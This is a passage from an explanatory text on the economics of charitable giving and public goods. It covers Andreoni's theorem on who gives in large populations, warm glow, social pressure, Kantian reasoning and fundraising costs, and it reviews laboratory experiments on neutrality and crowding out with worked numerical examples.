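This is a large-number approximation, and it is too low because it treats a handful of people as a large sample. We can check it by calculating how often the second-richest person also gives. If the richest person gives alone, they keep a fraction 1 − a of their wealth, so the second-richest gives only if they have more than that amount. In a Pareto distribution, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − a)^t, which also doesn't depend on the population size. With t = 1.5, it is about 15 percent when a = 0.1, so the richest person gives alone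 about 85 percent of the time. When a = 1/2, it is 65 percent, and the average number of givers is about two, while the approximation is only a half.

Supply also behaves differently because wealth has no maximum. A larger population tends to include larger fortunes, so the threshold and the total supply keep rising. With t = 1.5, a population a thousand times as large provides roughly a hundred times as much of the public good. The average gift per person still falls to about a tenth of what it was, and the share of people giving to about a thousandth.

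The gaps between the largest fortunes therefore determine whether a large population depends on a handful of people or on many rich people who still make up only a small share of it. A transfer to the givers also raises the supply less when there are more of them. In the population of a million with evenly spread wealth, moving one unit of money from non-contributors to contributors raises the supply by only 1/1,414 of a unit, compared with half a unit when there is a lone giver.

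### When some people care more than others

So far everyone has had the same tastes, so only wealth has determined who gives. People with different tastes have different wealth thresholds for giving. A person's a is the fraction of their wealth they would give if nobody else gave anything. If the total is 60, the threshold is 20 for someone with a = 3/4, 60 for someone with a = 1/2 and 540 for someone with a = 0.1.

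Andreoni's theorem allows for different tastes if there are few kinds of taste relative to the number of people. Each kind then has its own threshold. Andreoni and McGuire note that this approach is hard to extend to a population where everyone's tastes differ. They avoid the difficulty by ranking people by free-riding level, aw/(1 − a), which combines wealth and concern in a single number.

Suppose three people are deciding whether to support the same cause:

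| | Wealth (billions) | a | Free-riding level (billions) | Gift (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.75 |
| Ines | 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Hugo | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0 |

Fay and Ines supply 5.25 billion between them. That is below both of their free-riding levels but far above Hugo's, so he gives nothing.

Hugo is a hundred times richer than Fay, but he would give only if the others supplied less than about 1 billion. He would join them if he cared about five times as much, enough to give just over half a percent of his wealth when acting alone. For people who care only a little, the free-riding level is close to a times w, so someone with a tenth of the concern needs about ten times the wealth to have the same free-riding level.

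Who ends up giving depends on people's rank, not on the order in which they join the group. Andreoni and McGuire show that a newcomer who ranks above the current contributors can cause some of them to stop giving, but one who ranks below them all never does. If someone with 200 and a = 1/2 joined the original group of Ana, Ben and Cleo, that person would give 100, and both Ana and Ben would stop.

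Kotchen's simulations isolate the effect of differences in taste. Each of 200 people has 100, and the computer draws each person's a at random from a range around 0.5. The last column adds the free-riding level of someone whose a is at the top of the range.

| Range of a | Number giving | Public good | Highest possible free-riding level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 200 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 136.1 | 150 |
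| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17 | 191.3 | 233 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 20 | 288.9 | 400 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 19 | 429.6 | 900 |

Even a modest spread of tastes cuts the number of givers from 200 to 20, though the givers are no richer than anyone else. Total giving still rises, because the people who care most want more of the public good than the average person does and are willing to pay for it. They supply enough that everyone else stops giving.

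The claim that mainly the wealthiest give depends on wealth varying more than concern does. Suppose the ratio a/(1 − a) varies a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, while wealth runs from 10,000 to 100 billion. Anyone with 100 billion then has a free-riding level of at least 1 billion, which nobody with less than 1 billion can reach. The givers are therefore very rich, though not necessarily the richest. A few people willing to give nearly everything would change this, because someone with a = 0.99 ranks as high as someone 99 times richer with a = 1/2.

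### Why transfers are rarely neutral in a large population

Fries, Golding and Romano studied a slightly different model. According to Faias and colleagues, it shows that only one type of person, meaning people with the same tastes and wealth, contributes when the population is large but finite. Similarly, the Anas became the only contributors once there were four copies of each person. As long as the types have different free-riding levels, a large enough group of the highest-ranking type will always supply more than the amount at which the next type stops giving.

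Critics of the neutrality result found it implausible that almost any small redistribution of income would leave everything unchanged. Fries, Golding and Romano (1991) replied in *Private Provision of Public Goods and the Failure of the Neutrality Property* that in a large enough economy, the conditions for neutrality hold for only a negligible range of possible values of wealth and tastes. If only one type gives, any transfer between two types involves at least one person who gives nothing, so Warr's theorem does not apply.

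Transfers between two contributors of the same type are still neutral within the usual limit, but that limit falls as gifts shrink. In the evenly spread population of a million, even the richest person can lose no more than 0.14 before a transfer stops being neutral.

Their reply avoids the implausible prediction that a random transfer in a large population will usually be neutral, but it does so by predicting that hardly anybody gives, which is also implausible. Such a transfer may also change the total very little if the contributors, though a tiny share of the population, are numerous.

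### When people support different causes

All of these results assume that every donor gives to the same public good. Chung (2024) argues in *Differentiated Public Goods* that this assumption makes free riding look more common than it is. Someone who cares most about animal rights cannot rely on the gifts of a neighbour who gives only to journalism, even if each also values the other's cause.

In Chung's model, each person has one favourite cause and cares equally, but less, about all the others. It is worth giving to the favourite cause if nobody else supports it, but never to any other cause. The outcome then depends on how a society grows. Chung compares a New York that grows by admitting more people from the same places as its current residents with one that grows by admitting people from very different places.

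If the number of people grows much faster than the number of causes, each cause gains more and more supporters, who rely on one another to give. The share of their budget that each person gives then shrinks toward zero, as in Andreoni's theorem. If the number of causes keeps pace with the population, each cause has a limited number of supporters. There is then an equilibrium in which at least the richest supporter of each cause gives, so the share of the population that gives does not shrink toward zero. With ten supporters per cause, at least one person in ten gives.

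Suppose a million people divide into 100,000 groups of ten, each group cares only about its own cause, and wealth within every group is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The first row of the earlier table then applies to each group, so about 36 percent of the population gives, compared with 0.14 percent when everyone supports the same cause. Gifts total about 6.4 million instead of 99.9. With a thousand groups of a thousand people, only 4.4 percent give.

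Andreoni's theorem therefore still holds in Chung's model, but it applies within each cause, so the fraction of people who give depends on how many share the cause rather than on the size of the population. A cause with few supporters may receive gifts from a large fraction of them, while a cause with millions of supporters still receives gifts mainly from the wealthiest.

### Andreoni's conclusion about pure altruism

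Andreoni treated his theorem as evidence against the model, rather than as an explanation of why the rich give, because most households give something to charity. Chung quotes Andreoni's figure of over 85 percent, from two national surveys. Andreoni concluded that a model of giving based on pure altruism has "little, if any, predictive power" and that a realistic one must include other motives.

The surveys behind this objection count a household as a giver if it gives to any charity, so high overall participation is compatible with many separate causes that each have few contributors. Chung's model relies on this possibility. But Andreoni later extended the objection to individual organizations, arguing that the pure model is unlikely to describe National Public Radio or the American Red Cross. Dividing charity into causes can explain mass giving to a single organization only if its donors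 are supporting many different things within it.

The theorem also rests on assumptions, any of which can fail. People may give for reasons unrelated to the total supply, or they may not know how much others give. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni, 2007) favors warm glow, the satisfaction people get from their own act of giving, as the explanation. When many others already supply a great deal, the incentive to free ride is so strong that the only remaining reason to give is some direct benefit from giving. *Andreoni–McGuire algorithm and the limits of warm-glow giving* (Yildirim, 2014) extends the ranking by free-riding level to people with this motive.

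## Motives and costs that widen or narrow the group of givers

Warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving itself, can explain mass giving because it need not weaken as other people give more. *Giving with Impure Altruism* (Andreoni 1989) combines this motive with concern for the total supply of the public good. Other theories explain giving by private returns, social pressure or moral rules.

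### Warm glow

A person's satisfaction becomes u(x, G, g), so their own gift g matters both as part of the total G and for its own sake. Economists call someone with both motives an impure altruist.

Consider this version (the calculations for Ana, Ben and Cleo are again illustrations):

u = 0.45 ln x + 0.5 ln G + 0.05 ln g

Giving slightly more lowers satisfaction by 0.45/x per unit of money and raises it by 0.5/G + 0.05/g. In a very large population G is huge, so 0.5/G is close to zero. But 0.05/g does not depend on what others give, and it grows without limit as g approaches zero, so everyone gives something. In the limit, 0.45/(w − g) = 0.05/g, so each person gives a tenth of their wealth. Ana gives 10 out of 100, Ben 8 out of 80 and Cleo 3 out of 30.

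Small donors keep giving, but the rich may still provide much of the money. In this example, each person's share of total giving equals their share of total wealth. If wealth follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, the richest 1 percent own about a fifth of all wealth and would give about a fifth of the money.

Warm glow also breaks neutrality. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, concluded that a transfer from a less altruistic person to a more altruistic one raises the total. Altruism here is measured as a ratio. The numerator is the share of an extra unit of wealth that a person would give. The denominator is the share of an extra unit of other people's gifts that would remain after this person cut their own gift in response. The ratio is always 1 for a pure altruist, because the total they choose depends only on the sum of their own wealth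 and other people's gifts. Warm glow lowers it below 1. In the model from *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002), the effect of a small transfer is proportional to the recipient's ratio minus the payer's.

When Ana, Ben and Cleo are the only three people, they give about 43, 27 and 5. Ana would give 0.54 of an extra unit of wealth. If the others gave an extra unit, 0.65 of it would remain after she reduced her own gift. The ratio of the first number to the second is 0.83 for Ana, 0.71 for Ben and 0.22 for Cleo. Moving 10 units of wealth from Ana to Ben lowers total giving only from 74.6 to 74.3, so neutrality is still a good approximation. Moving the first unit from Ana to Cleo lowers the total by about 0.3.

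All three have the same tastes, so a higher ratio does not mean a person is kinder. Ana already gives so much that the warm glow from one more unit hardly changes, and she responds to the others almost as a pure altruist would. Cleo gives little and mostly keeps her gift the same whatever the others do.

### Why crowding out becomes complete or disappears

Suppose an outside grant pays for one more unit of the public good. One impure altruist responds by cutting their gift by part of a unit, a second offsets part of what is left, and so on. With enough people, these cuts could cancel the whole grant even though everyone enjoys giving. But as the total grows, each person cares less about a further unit and so cuts their gift by less in response to it. Ribar and Wilhelm asked which effect is stronger.

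When others give one more unit, a share s of it remains after a giver adjusts their own gift. If A is the sum of (1 − s)/s over all givers, they crowd out a share A/(1 + A) of a small grant. In the basic model with a = 1/2, each giver has s = 1/2 and adds 1 to A, so two givers crowd out two-thirds of the grant.

In the warm-glow example above, each person's term shrinks roughly with the square of the population, so A falls to zero even though there are more terms to add. Crowding out also falls to zero. If satisfaction is instead ½ ln x + ½ ln(G + g), people count their own gifts double and everyone else's once. Each giver then has s = 3/4 regardless of population size, so A grows with the number of givers and crowding out becomes complete.

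The table gives the total supply for each version, with the share of a small grant that givers crowd out in brackets.

| Copies of Ana, Ben and Cleo | No warm glow | Own gifts count double | Separate warm-glow term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 (67%) | 72 (40%) | 75 (49%) |
| 10 | 91 (91%) | 157 (87%) | 283 (25%) |
| 100 | 99 (99%) | 194 (97%) | 2,174 (3%) |

People who count their own gifts double still free ride, but only once others give more. Ana now stops giving when others supply 200, up from 100, and the Anas are still the only givers in the bottom row. With the separate term, all 300 people give.

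Ribar and Wilhelm proved that partial crowding out survives in a large population only if each person's term shrinks exactly as fast as the population grows. Crowding out vanishes as the population grows if the warm glow from the first dollar never fades, however large the total becomes. In their example, where taxes on the donors pay for the government's spending, crowding out falls from 70 percent with one donor to 37 percent with ten, 15 percent with fifty and 9 percent with a hundred.

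Their proof treats donors as identical, although they say the main results carry over to mixed populations. Yildirim restated the theorem for people who differ, using free-riding levels. If everyone has a finite free-riding level, crowding out becomes complete as the population grows. If more than a negligible fraction of people would never free ride, crowding out falls to zero, and only those people still give. They behave as if they cared only about the warm glow, because the total is so large that another unit hardly matters to them.

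This could explain why laboratory groups of a few people show substantial crowding out while data on large charities, including Ribar and Wilhelm's own, show little. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, point out that an impure altruist's response also depends on how much others already give, so a single measurement of crowding out is not enough to tell how strong the warm glow is.

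The theory does not explain where warm glow comes from or why someone feels it for one charity and not another. Almost any pattern of gifts would fit some assumption about who feels it, so a warm-glow explanation needs independent evidence.

### When giving also brings a private return

One contribution can produce both a public and a private benefit, which economists call joint products. Cornes and Sandler's *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984) introduced the idea into this literature. A donor may gain a reputation, and a company that improves shared software gets a better product. An AI company may also benefit from its own safety research. The mathematics can be the same as for warm glow, with g standing for the private return.

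Suppose Cleo, the poorest of the three, gets back 60 percent of whatever she contributes, while Ana and Ben get nothing back. A gift of 1 then costs her only 0.4, which raises her free-riding level from 30 to 75 when a = 1/2 and there is no warm glow. She becomes a contributor and gives 11.25, while Ana gives 36.25 and Ben gives 16.25, for a total of 63.75.

Transfers between people with different returns change the total contributed. If Ana gives Cleo 4, the total rises to 65.25, because each unit of Cleo's own money pays for 2.5 units of contributions. Moving money from a rich contributor to a poorer person with the same tastes usually lowers the total.

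Givers who get a private return can respond to others' contributions by contributing more themselves, an effect known as crowding in. If several companies build on the same software, one company's improvement may make the next improvement more valuable to another company. Ribar and Wilhelm credit Cornes and Sandler's later work with a detailed analysis of this effect.

Private returns best explain contributions when the contributor can use the result or take credit for it, but they do not explain anonymous gifts to strangers. To separate concern for others from donors' own consumption, Ribar and Wilhelm studied American gifts to overseas relief, from which donors were unlikely to gain materially.

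### Social pressure

Some people give because refusing is uncomfortable. *“Giving” in to social pressure* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) models this discomfort. A person whom a fundraiser asks directly loses satisfaction for each unit by which their gift falls short of a social norm, such as the average past gift or the amount the fundraiser suggests. Giving more than the norm brings no reward.

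Suppose the norm is 10, a = 1/2, and social pressure reduces a person's satisfaction by 0.02 for each unit they give below the norm. Cleo, who gave nothing in the basic model, now gives 10. Ana and Ben already gave more than the norm, so they feel no pressure, but because Cleo now gives, they cut their gifts from 40 and 20 to 36.7 and 16.7. The total rises only from 60 to 63.3. Gifts move towards the norm from above and below, as Name-Correa and Yildirim predict.

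Cleo is worse off as a result. Her product of private consumption and public good falls from 1,800 to about 1,267, while Ana's and Ben's rise from 3,600 to about 4,011. When everyone has the same tastes and would have given something anyway, pressure also favours the wealthier donors, because they benefit from poorer donors' extra gifts.

In a large population, only people who would never free ride under pressure still give, and they give only because of the pressure. With the preferences above, these are the people with more than (1 − a)/0.02, or 25. This threshold does not rise with the population, unlike the one in Andreoni's theorem. However many copies of each person there are, each Ana and each Ben gives 10 and each Cleo gives about 5.

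Redistribution can then have the opposite effect from the one in the basic model. If every Ana hands 2 to a Cleo, the Anas still give 10 because of the norm, while each Cleo raises her gift from about 5 to about 7. Name-Correa and Yildirim prove more generally that, with strong enough pressure, an equalizing transfer cannot reduce the supply, and may increase it, if it goes from someone who would otherwise give less than the norm to someone who would otherwise give nothing.

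If people can avoid the fundraiser, those who would give least have the strongest reason to do so. Name-Correa and Yildirim report that in door-to-door experiments by DellaVigna and colleagues, between 9 and 25 percent of households avoided the fundraiser when they could, which reduced total giving by 28 to 42 percent. A fundraiser who wants to save on visits should approach people in the middle of the income distribution, because the poorest would hide and pressure does not change what the richest give.

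Pressure to meet a norm can also produce too much of the public good if the norm is above the efficient gift. The basic model takes the norm as given. When Name-Correa and Yildirim instead use the current average gift as the norm, similar donors all give the same amount, but several amounts are possible, so the model does not predict how much people give.

### Reciprocity and Kantian reasoning

Britain's lifeboat service runs on voluntary contributions. Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, argued that no theory in which people simply maximize their own satisfaction, even if they are altruistic, could explain a public good that many people fund with small gifts. The safety of the people a lifeboat rescues is a public good for everyone who cares about them, so each still has a reason to let the others pay.

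Sugden instead proposed a moral rule. If everyone else in a group contributes at least a certain amount, and you would want everyone, including yourself, to contribute at least that much, the rule requires you to do so too. It forbids free riding on people who contribute, but it never requires you to contribute more than everyone else.

In the basic model, with a hundred people who each have 100 and a = 1/2, each person gives 0.99. If each could choose one gift for everybody to make, they would choose 50. Under Sugden's rule, any common gift between 0.99 and 50 is an equilibrium, in which each person gives that amount because everyone else does. If the common gift were below 0.99, self-interest would lead people to give more, and nobody is obliged to give more than 50.

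The same rule therefore allows generous giving by the whole population or almost none, without predicting which. A small transfer within the range need not change the total, because the old common gift can remain an equilibrium. This differs from Warr's neutrality because whoever loses the money keeps giving the same amount and has less to live on.

Unequal wealth also makes the rule harder to apply, because people must agree on what counts as an equal contribution. Sugden allows contributions to be measured in hours of work, in money or as a share of income. The rule obliges rich people to give more than poor people if the measure is a share of income, but not if it is money.

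Under Kantian reasoning, each person gives what they would want everyone to give, regardless of what others give. Sugden doubted that many people would accept this, since it obliges them to help those who refuse to help in return.

The economist John Roemer proposed a more recent version, the Kantian equilibrium, in which nobody would want all contributions to rise or fall in the same proportion. With a = 1/2, everyone gives half their wealth, which is efficient. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* that unequal people may still fail to agree on this outcome, even if they can trust one another to keep their promises.

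Their first barrier is that the poorer person may lose. In their two-person model, the poorer person gains from the change only if the richer has less than 1.25 times as much. Ana and Ben, with 100 and 80, are at this limit. Without Cleo, ordinary voluntary giving still supplies 60 and leaves each with a product of 3,600. If both give half, the supply rises to 90. Ana's product rises to 50 × 90 = 4,500, but Ben's stays at 40 × 90 = 3,600.

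If Ben had only 78, he would refuse. Ana could persuade him by first handing him 5, which would leave both better off than under ordinary giving. The transfer would not change the supply under ordinary giving, but here it gets Ben to agree to a larger supply.

Ana and Ben may also disagree about whether to scale their contributions or their private consumption. If they scale consumption, they can supply the same 90 and keep 45 each. Ben prefers this, while Ana prefers that each give half. Any feasible division of the 90 they keep is an equilibrium when they scale consumption, so they would still have to bargain over who keeps how much. Kantian reasoning can lead everyone to contribute, but people need to settle these questions first.

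### Caring about other people's whole welfare

In *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, Banerjee considers people who, unlike pure altruists, care how much others have to live on. Each person values a fraction of everyone else's satisfaction in addition to their own.

There is still a wealth threshold, and all contributors keep the same amount for themselves, so a transfer between contributors remains neutral within the usual limit. But the rich may now give too much.

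Suppose Ana has 190 and Ben and Cleo have 10 each, with a = 1/2, and each person values another's satisfaction at half their own. Ana gives 126.7, although the efficient amount for the group is 105. She would like to help Ben and Cleo, but in this model she cannot give them money, so she buys more of the public good instead. If she can make private gifts, she gives each of them 16.25 and the supply falls to 105. Banerjee concludes that public goods cannot replace income transfers to the poor when inequality is extreme.

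This kind of altruism could also sustain giving in a large population, but only under the demanding assumption that people care as much about each other person as the population grows. In a population of a hundred copies each of the original Ana, Ben and Cleo, if everyone values each of the other 299 people's satisfaction at half their own, every Ana and every Ben gives, and the supply is about 7,700 instead of 99. If people instead spread a fixed amount of concern across everyone else, the share who give shrinks as the population grows, as in the basic model.

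### Whom a charity can afford to ask

Asking for money is expensive, and someone willing to give may never do so unless a charity asks. *A Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising with Costly Solicitations* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2013) cites estimates that the average charity spends 5 to 25 percent of its donations on fundraising. In their model a charity approaches only people who will give more than it costs to ask them.

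To find these people, the charity can subtract the cost of asking each person from that person's wealth, then use Andreoni and McGuire's ranking by free-riding level. In one example, three people all have a = 0.0342. Two have wealth of 87 and cost 0.1 and 1 to ask, while the third has 90 and costs 5.5. The charity asks only the first two because the richest person is too expensive to ask.

When every person costs the same to ask, the charity starts with the richest and works down. It becomes more cautious with each person it asks, because the next one can rely on the gifts of those already asked. If two people have the same low level of concern, the one with wealth of 90 is worth asking at any cost up to 90, but the one with 87 is worth asking only at a cost below about 2.3.

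These costs can break neutrality even among people who would all give without them. Suppose Ana has 100 and Ben 80, with a = 1/2, and asking either costs 20. The charity asks both and has 46.7 left after its costs. If Ben transfers 15 to Ana, he would give only 18.3, less than the cost of asking him, so the charity asks Ana alone and has 47.5 left. Without fundraising costs, the same transfer would leave the supply at 60. Greater inequality increases the supply here because the charity can raise money from fewer people and so spends less on asking.

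A government grant leads the charity to ask fewer people for donations, and those it still asks give less. The charity's reduced fundraising therefore causes part of the crowding out, but total donations still fall by less than the grant in this model.

Warm glow has the opposite effect, because it makes more people worth asking. Yet even a reliable small gift may not cover the cost of asking for it. In the earlier example of a very large population in which everyone gives a tenth of their wealth, suppose asking each person costs 4 and donors ignore this cost. The charity would ask the Anas and Bens, who give 10 and 8, but not the Cleos, who would give 3. Its donor list would then include only the wealthier two-thirds of the population, although the Cleos would have given if asked.

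## What laboratory experiments found

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets each player's starting money and how much the public good is worth to them, so the theory predicts exactly how much each player will give. Players divide tokens between a private account, which pays only them, and a group account, which pays everyone in the group. In small groups, total giving responds to redistribution roughly as the theory predicts. But most poorer players give a little when the theory predicts they will give nothing.

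### Which experiments can test the theory

Most experiments use a linear game, in which every token given pays the same amount however many the group has already given. In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) put people in groups of four. A token kept paid its owner 1 cent, while a token given paid half a cent to each of the four, or 2 cents in all. The group earned most if everyone gave everything, but each player always earned more by keeping a token. The theory therefore predicts that neither rich nor poor players will give anything.

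This means the linear game cannot be used to test neutrality or crowding out, because players who give nothing have no gifts to cut. It also cannot show whether poorer players stop giving before richer ones do. Testing these questions requires nonlinear payoffs, so that the value of keeping another token depends on how many a player has already kept or how many the group has given.

Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009), in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, used payoffs of this kind in Montpellier. The first token a player keeps is worth 40 points, and each further token kept is worth 2 points less than the one before. Every token given pays 15 points to each member of the group. The thirteenth token kept is worth 16 points and the fourteenth 14, so a player who wants to earn as much as possible keeps 13 tokens and gives away the rest, or gives nothing if they have 13 or fewer.

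The threshold wealth in this game is 13, whatever the others do. This makes the best choice easier to find, but it leaves out part of the theory, because players have no reason to give less when others give more. According to the economist Simon Gächter, predicted gifts in the usual experiment on voluntary contributions do not depend on what others give.

*The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) reports an earlier experiment, with groups of three, that came closer to the basic model. As Maurice and colleagues describe the design, a player who kept x when the group gave G earned x + G + xG. A player does best by giving half the amount by which their income exceeds the others' total gifts, as Ana, Ben and Cleo did when a = 1/2. The threshold for giving therefore rises with the total given. One drawback is that players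 could give only whole tokens, so several combinations of gifts fitted the same predicted total and players could not be sure which of them should give more.

### Transfers among people who all give

Maurice and colleagues tested neutrality with 128 students in 32 groups of four. Each group had 80 tokens per round. In some groups everyone had 20 tokens, and in others two players had 15 and two had 25. Everyone had more than the threshold of 13, so the predicted total was 28 in both kinds of group. Players with 20 tokens were predicted to give 7 each, those with 15 to give 2, and those with 25 to give 12.

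In the first ten rounds, groups with equal incomes gave an average of 38.0 tokens per round and groups with unequal incomes gave 38.2. (Group totals here are the papers' average gifts per player multiplied by four.) Both figures are well above 28, but they are almost identical, as neutrality requires.

The students then learned that they would play ten more rounds. Half of the groups kept the same incomes, while the others switched from equal to unequal or the reverse. Average giving fell from 40.5 to 36.5 in the groups that became unequal and from 34.9 to 32.9 in those that became equal. It also fell slightly in the groups that did not switch, but none of these declines was statistically significant.

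However, the experiment had only eight groups in each condition, and contributions varied widely between groups. Players in one group gave an average of more than 18 of their 20 tokens, while those in another gave about 5. The experiment could easily have missed a change of several tokens, so the results are compatible with either exact neutrality or a modest departure from it.

Individual players adjusted less than the theory predicts. When incomes became unequal, those who lost 5 tokens cut their gifts by 4.5, while those who gained 5 raised theirs by only 2.5. When incomes became equal again, the cuts averaged 3.7 and the increases 2.7. The total stayed roughly constant because both those who lost tokens and those who gained them under-reacted. Maurice and colleagues call the gap between the cuts and the increases insignificant in the version of the paper published in 2013, though it looked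 large in the 2009 version.

Chan, Mestelman and Muller reviewed experiments with groups of three and similarly concluded that total gifts support neutrality among contributors, but individual gifts do not match the predictions. *Heterogeneity and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, by Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, is less favourable to the theory, which predicted that greater differences between players would not affect totals. Buckley and Croson report that groups with unequal incomes in that study gave more. Some of those groups could communicate, though, and the prediction applies only when players cannot.

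### A compulsory contribution

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested whether a tax spent on the public good fully crowds out gifts. Participants played in groups of three, with 7 tokens each. They read their earnings from a table based on the same kind of preferences as Ana's, so a player's best gift fell as the other two gave more. In equilibrium each player gives 3 tokens, although all three would earn more if everyone gave 6.

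Other players faced a table with a compulsory contribution of 2 tokens each built in. They should have added 1 token each, which would have kept the total at 3 per player.

Without the compulsory contribution, players gave an average of 2.78 tokens. With it, they added 1.35 to the 2 they had to give, for a total of 3.35. Voluntary gifts therefore fell by 1.43 tokens, or 71.5 percent of the compulsory amount rather than the predicted 100 percent.

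Part of the shortfall comes from the limit on neutrality, because someone who would have given only 0 or 1 token cannot fully offset a compulsory contribution of 2. Among players without a compulsory contribution, about 16 percent of choices were 0 or 1 token. Raising those choices to 2 and leaving the rest unchanged would have increased the average contribution to about 3.03, which accounts for a little less than half of the difference between the two conditions.

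The rest came from more generous choices. When players had to contribute 2 tokens, they gave a total of 4 or more 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when there was no compulsory contribution. Andreoni suggests that people who enjoy giving may also fear that others will take advantage of them, and that a guaranteed minimum from everyone reduces this fear.

Repetition may also have encouraged generosity, since a player might give more hoping the others would do the same. To limit this, Andreoni formed new groups after every four rounds. In the last round of each set, when a gift could no longer influence the same partners, crowding out rose to 84 percent. So strategic giving probably explains some of the departure from the theory, but not all of it.

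Confusion seems a less likely explanation. Andreoni asked 72 of the 108 players two questions about the most profitable choice, and 87.5 percent answered both correctly. Two other versions of the compulsory contribution, differing only in how the table looked, produced averages of 3.35 and 3.50, close to the original result.

### Rich and poor players in the linear game

In the linear game, a purely self-interested player gives nothing, whatever their income, so the game cannot test the theory's prediction about who will give. It can show how people share the burden when they give anyway. Buckley and Croson formed nine groups in which two players received 25 tokens per round and two received 50. Over ten rounds, the poorer players gave about as many tokens as the richer ones, so the share of income they gave was about 11 percentage points higher.

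Richer and poorer players also gave equal amounts when Buckley and Croson compared them by accumulated earnings instead of by the tokens they received each round. This contradicts theories that people give to reduce inequality, because equal gifts leave the richer players just as far ahead.

Buckley and Croson's explanation is that each player felt obliged to give a quarter of the group's total. This resembles Sugden's rule of reciprocity, with contributions measured in tokens rather than as a share of income. As evidence, they found that players who gave less than a quarter of the total in one round tended to give more in the next, closing about 56 percent of the gap on average.

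That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a player who happened to give very little in one round would tend to give more in the next even if gifts varied at random. In Montpellier, Maurice and colleagues found that players gave slightly more after rounds in which their group had given more, although the payoffs gave them no reason to. Habit may explain part of this result, because the group's total includes the player's own earlier gift.

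People may also see a fair contribution as an equal share of income. *Equity theory and the voluntary provision of public goods*, by Chan, Godby and colleagues, proposes a model in which people feel distress if they give a larger or smaller share than others do. Rich and poor players gave the same share in an experiment by Rapoport and Suleiman, where the group received the public good only if gifts reached a target. The standard people follow may therefore depend on the game. Under either standard, poorer players give something as long as others do.

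Buckley and Croson describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which everyone had the same income but some players earned more than others from each token given to the public good. A player's own return strongly affected how much that player gave.

Unequal incomes usually reduce total giving in linear games. Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger (2012) report in *The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment* that Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 studies found a significant negative effect. This is compatible with the claim that inequality can raise supply, which concerns situations where self-interest leads at least some people to give. But it suggests that inequality can weaken whatever sense of obligation leads people to give in the linear game.

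The experimenter handed out the incomes in these studies a few minutes earlier, and real wealth may have a different effect. Georgantzis and Proestakis asked participants about their actual disposable income before forming groups. Rouaix and colleagues report that inequality increased giving in this experiment. People who were rich both inside and outside the laboratory gave the largest share of their tokens, and people who were poor in both gave the smallest. But in rural Colombia, Cardenas studied villagers who knew one another's real wealth and found that inequality reduced contributions.

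### When poorer players should stop giving

The most direct tests of the theory make some players so poor that it predicts they will give nothing. The most unequal groups that Chan and colleagues studied in 1996 had one rich player and two poor ones, and the theory predicted that only the rich player would give. To illustrate with invented incomes, if three players have 20 tokens each, the theory predicts that they will give 15 in total. If one has 40 and the others have 10 each, it predicts that the rich player will give 20 and the others nothing. In the experiment, group totals rose with inequality, as predicted, but the poor players gave more than predicted and the rich players gave less.

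Rouaix and colleagues tested the same idea with the Montpellier payoffs, which give a single equilibrium. They again used groups of four with a total of 80 tokens per round. In equal groups everyone had 20, while in unequal groups two players had 5 and two had 35. The players with 5 were below the threshold of 13, so they were predicted to give nothing, while the players with 35 were predicted to give 22 each. Inequality should therefore raise the total given from 28 to 44.

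The table compares this experiment with the earlier one, in which the poorer players had 15 tokens and should have kept giving. The first two rows show average totals for the first ten rounds, and the last two show the change after a redistribution.

| | Poorer players have 15: predicted | Observed | Poorer players have 5: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 28 | 38.0 | 28 | 37.8 |
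| Unequal groups | 28 | 38.2 | 44 | 51.3 |
| Change from equal to unequal | 0 | −4.0 | +16 | +8.4 |
| Change from unequal to equal | 0 | −2.0 | −16 | −15.7 |

Mild inequality made almost no difference to the total, while strong inequality raised it by 13.5 tokens in the first ten rounds. Giving tends to fall as people repeat the game, which makes an increase after redistribution look smaller and a decrease look larger. Averaging the two orders largely removes this effect. By that measure, strong inequality raised the total by about 12 tokens and mild inequality lowered it by about 1.

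Total contributions therefore moved in the predicted direction, by about three-quarters or more of the predicted amount, when the theory implied that the set of contributors would change. They hardly moved when it implied that the set would stay the same. But the two papers report identical averages for the groups with equal incomes throughout, so they appear to share those groups and are not fully independent tests.

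The poor gained less than the theory predicts. When incomes become unequal, a player whose income falls from 20 to 5 loses 184 points of private earnings but should gain 240 from the larger public good, so total earnings should rise from 784 to 840. In the groups that became unequal, the earnings of players who became poor went from 897 to 864, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When incomes were equal, these groups had already given 40 tokens instead of the predicted 28, which raised earnings above the prediction. The public good therefore grew too little afterward to make up for what the poor lost.

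### Whether poorer players give nothing

In the groups that went through a redistribution, only 3 of the 16 poor players in each order gave nothing in any of the ten rounds, and only one of the 16 groups had exactly the two non-contributors that the theory predicts. When Rouaix and colleagues counted anyone who gave nothing in at least five of the ten rounds as a non-contributor, still only 6 poor players qualified in one order and 7 in the other, and four of the 16 groups had two non-contributors.

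The poor players gave little, though. They gave an average of 1.2 or 1.5 tokens each, depending on the order, while the rich players gave about 23 each, so the poor pair supplied 5 or 6 percent of the total. In groups that were unequal throughout, the poor players gave more, about 2.6 of their 5 tokens each, but together they still supplied less than a tenth of the total. The theory is wrong about how many people in these groups give, but it is nearly right about the share that comes from the rich.

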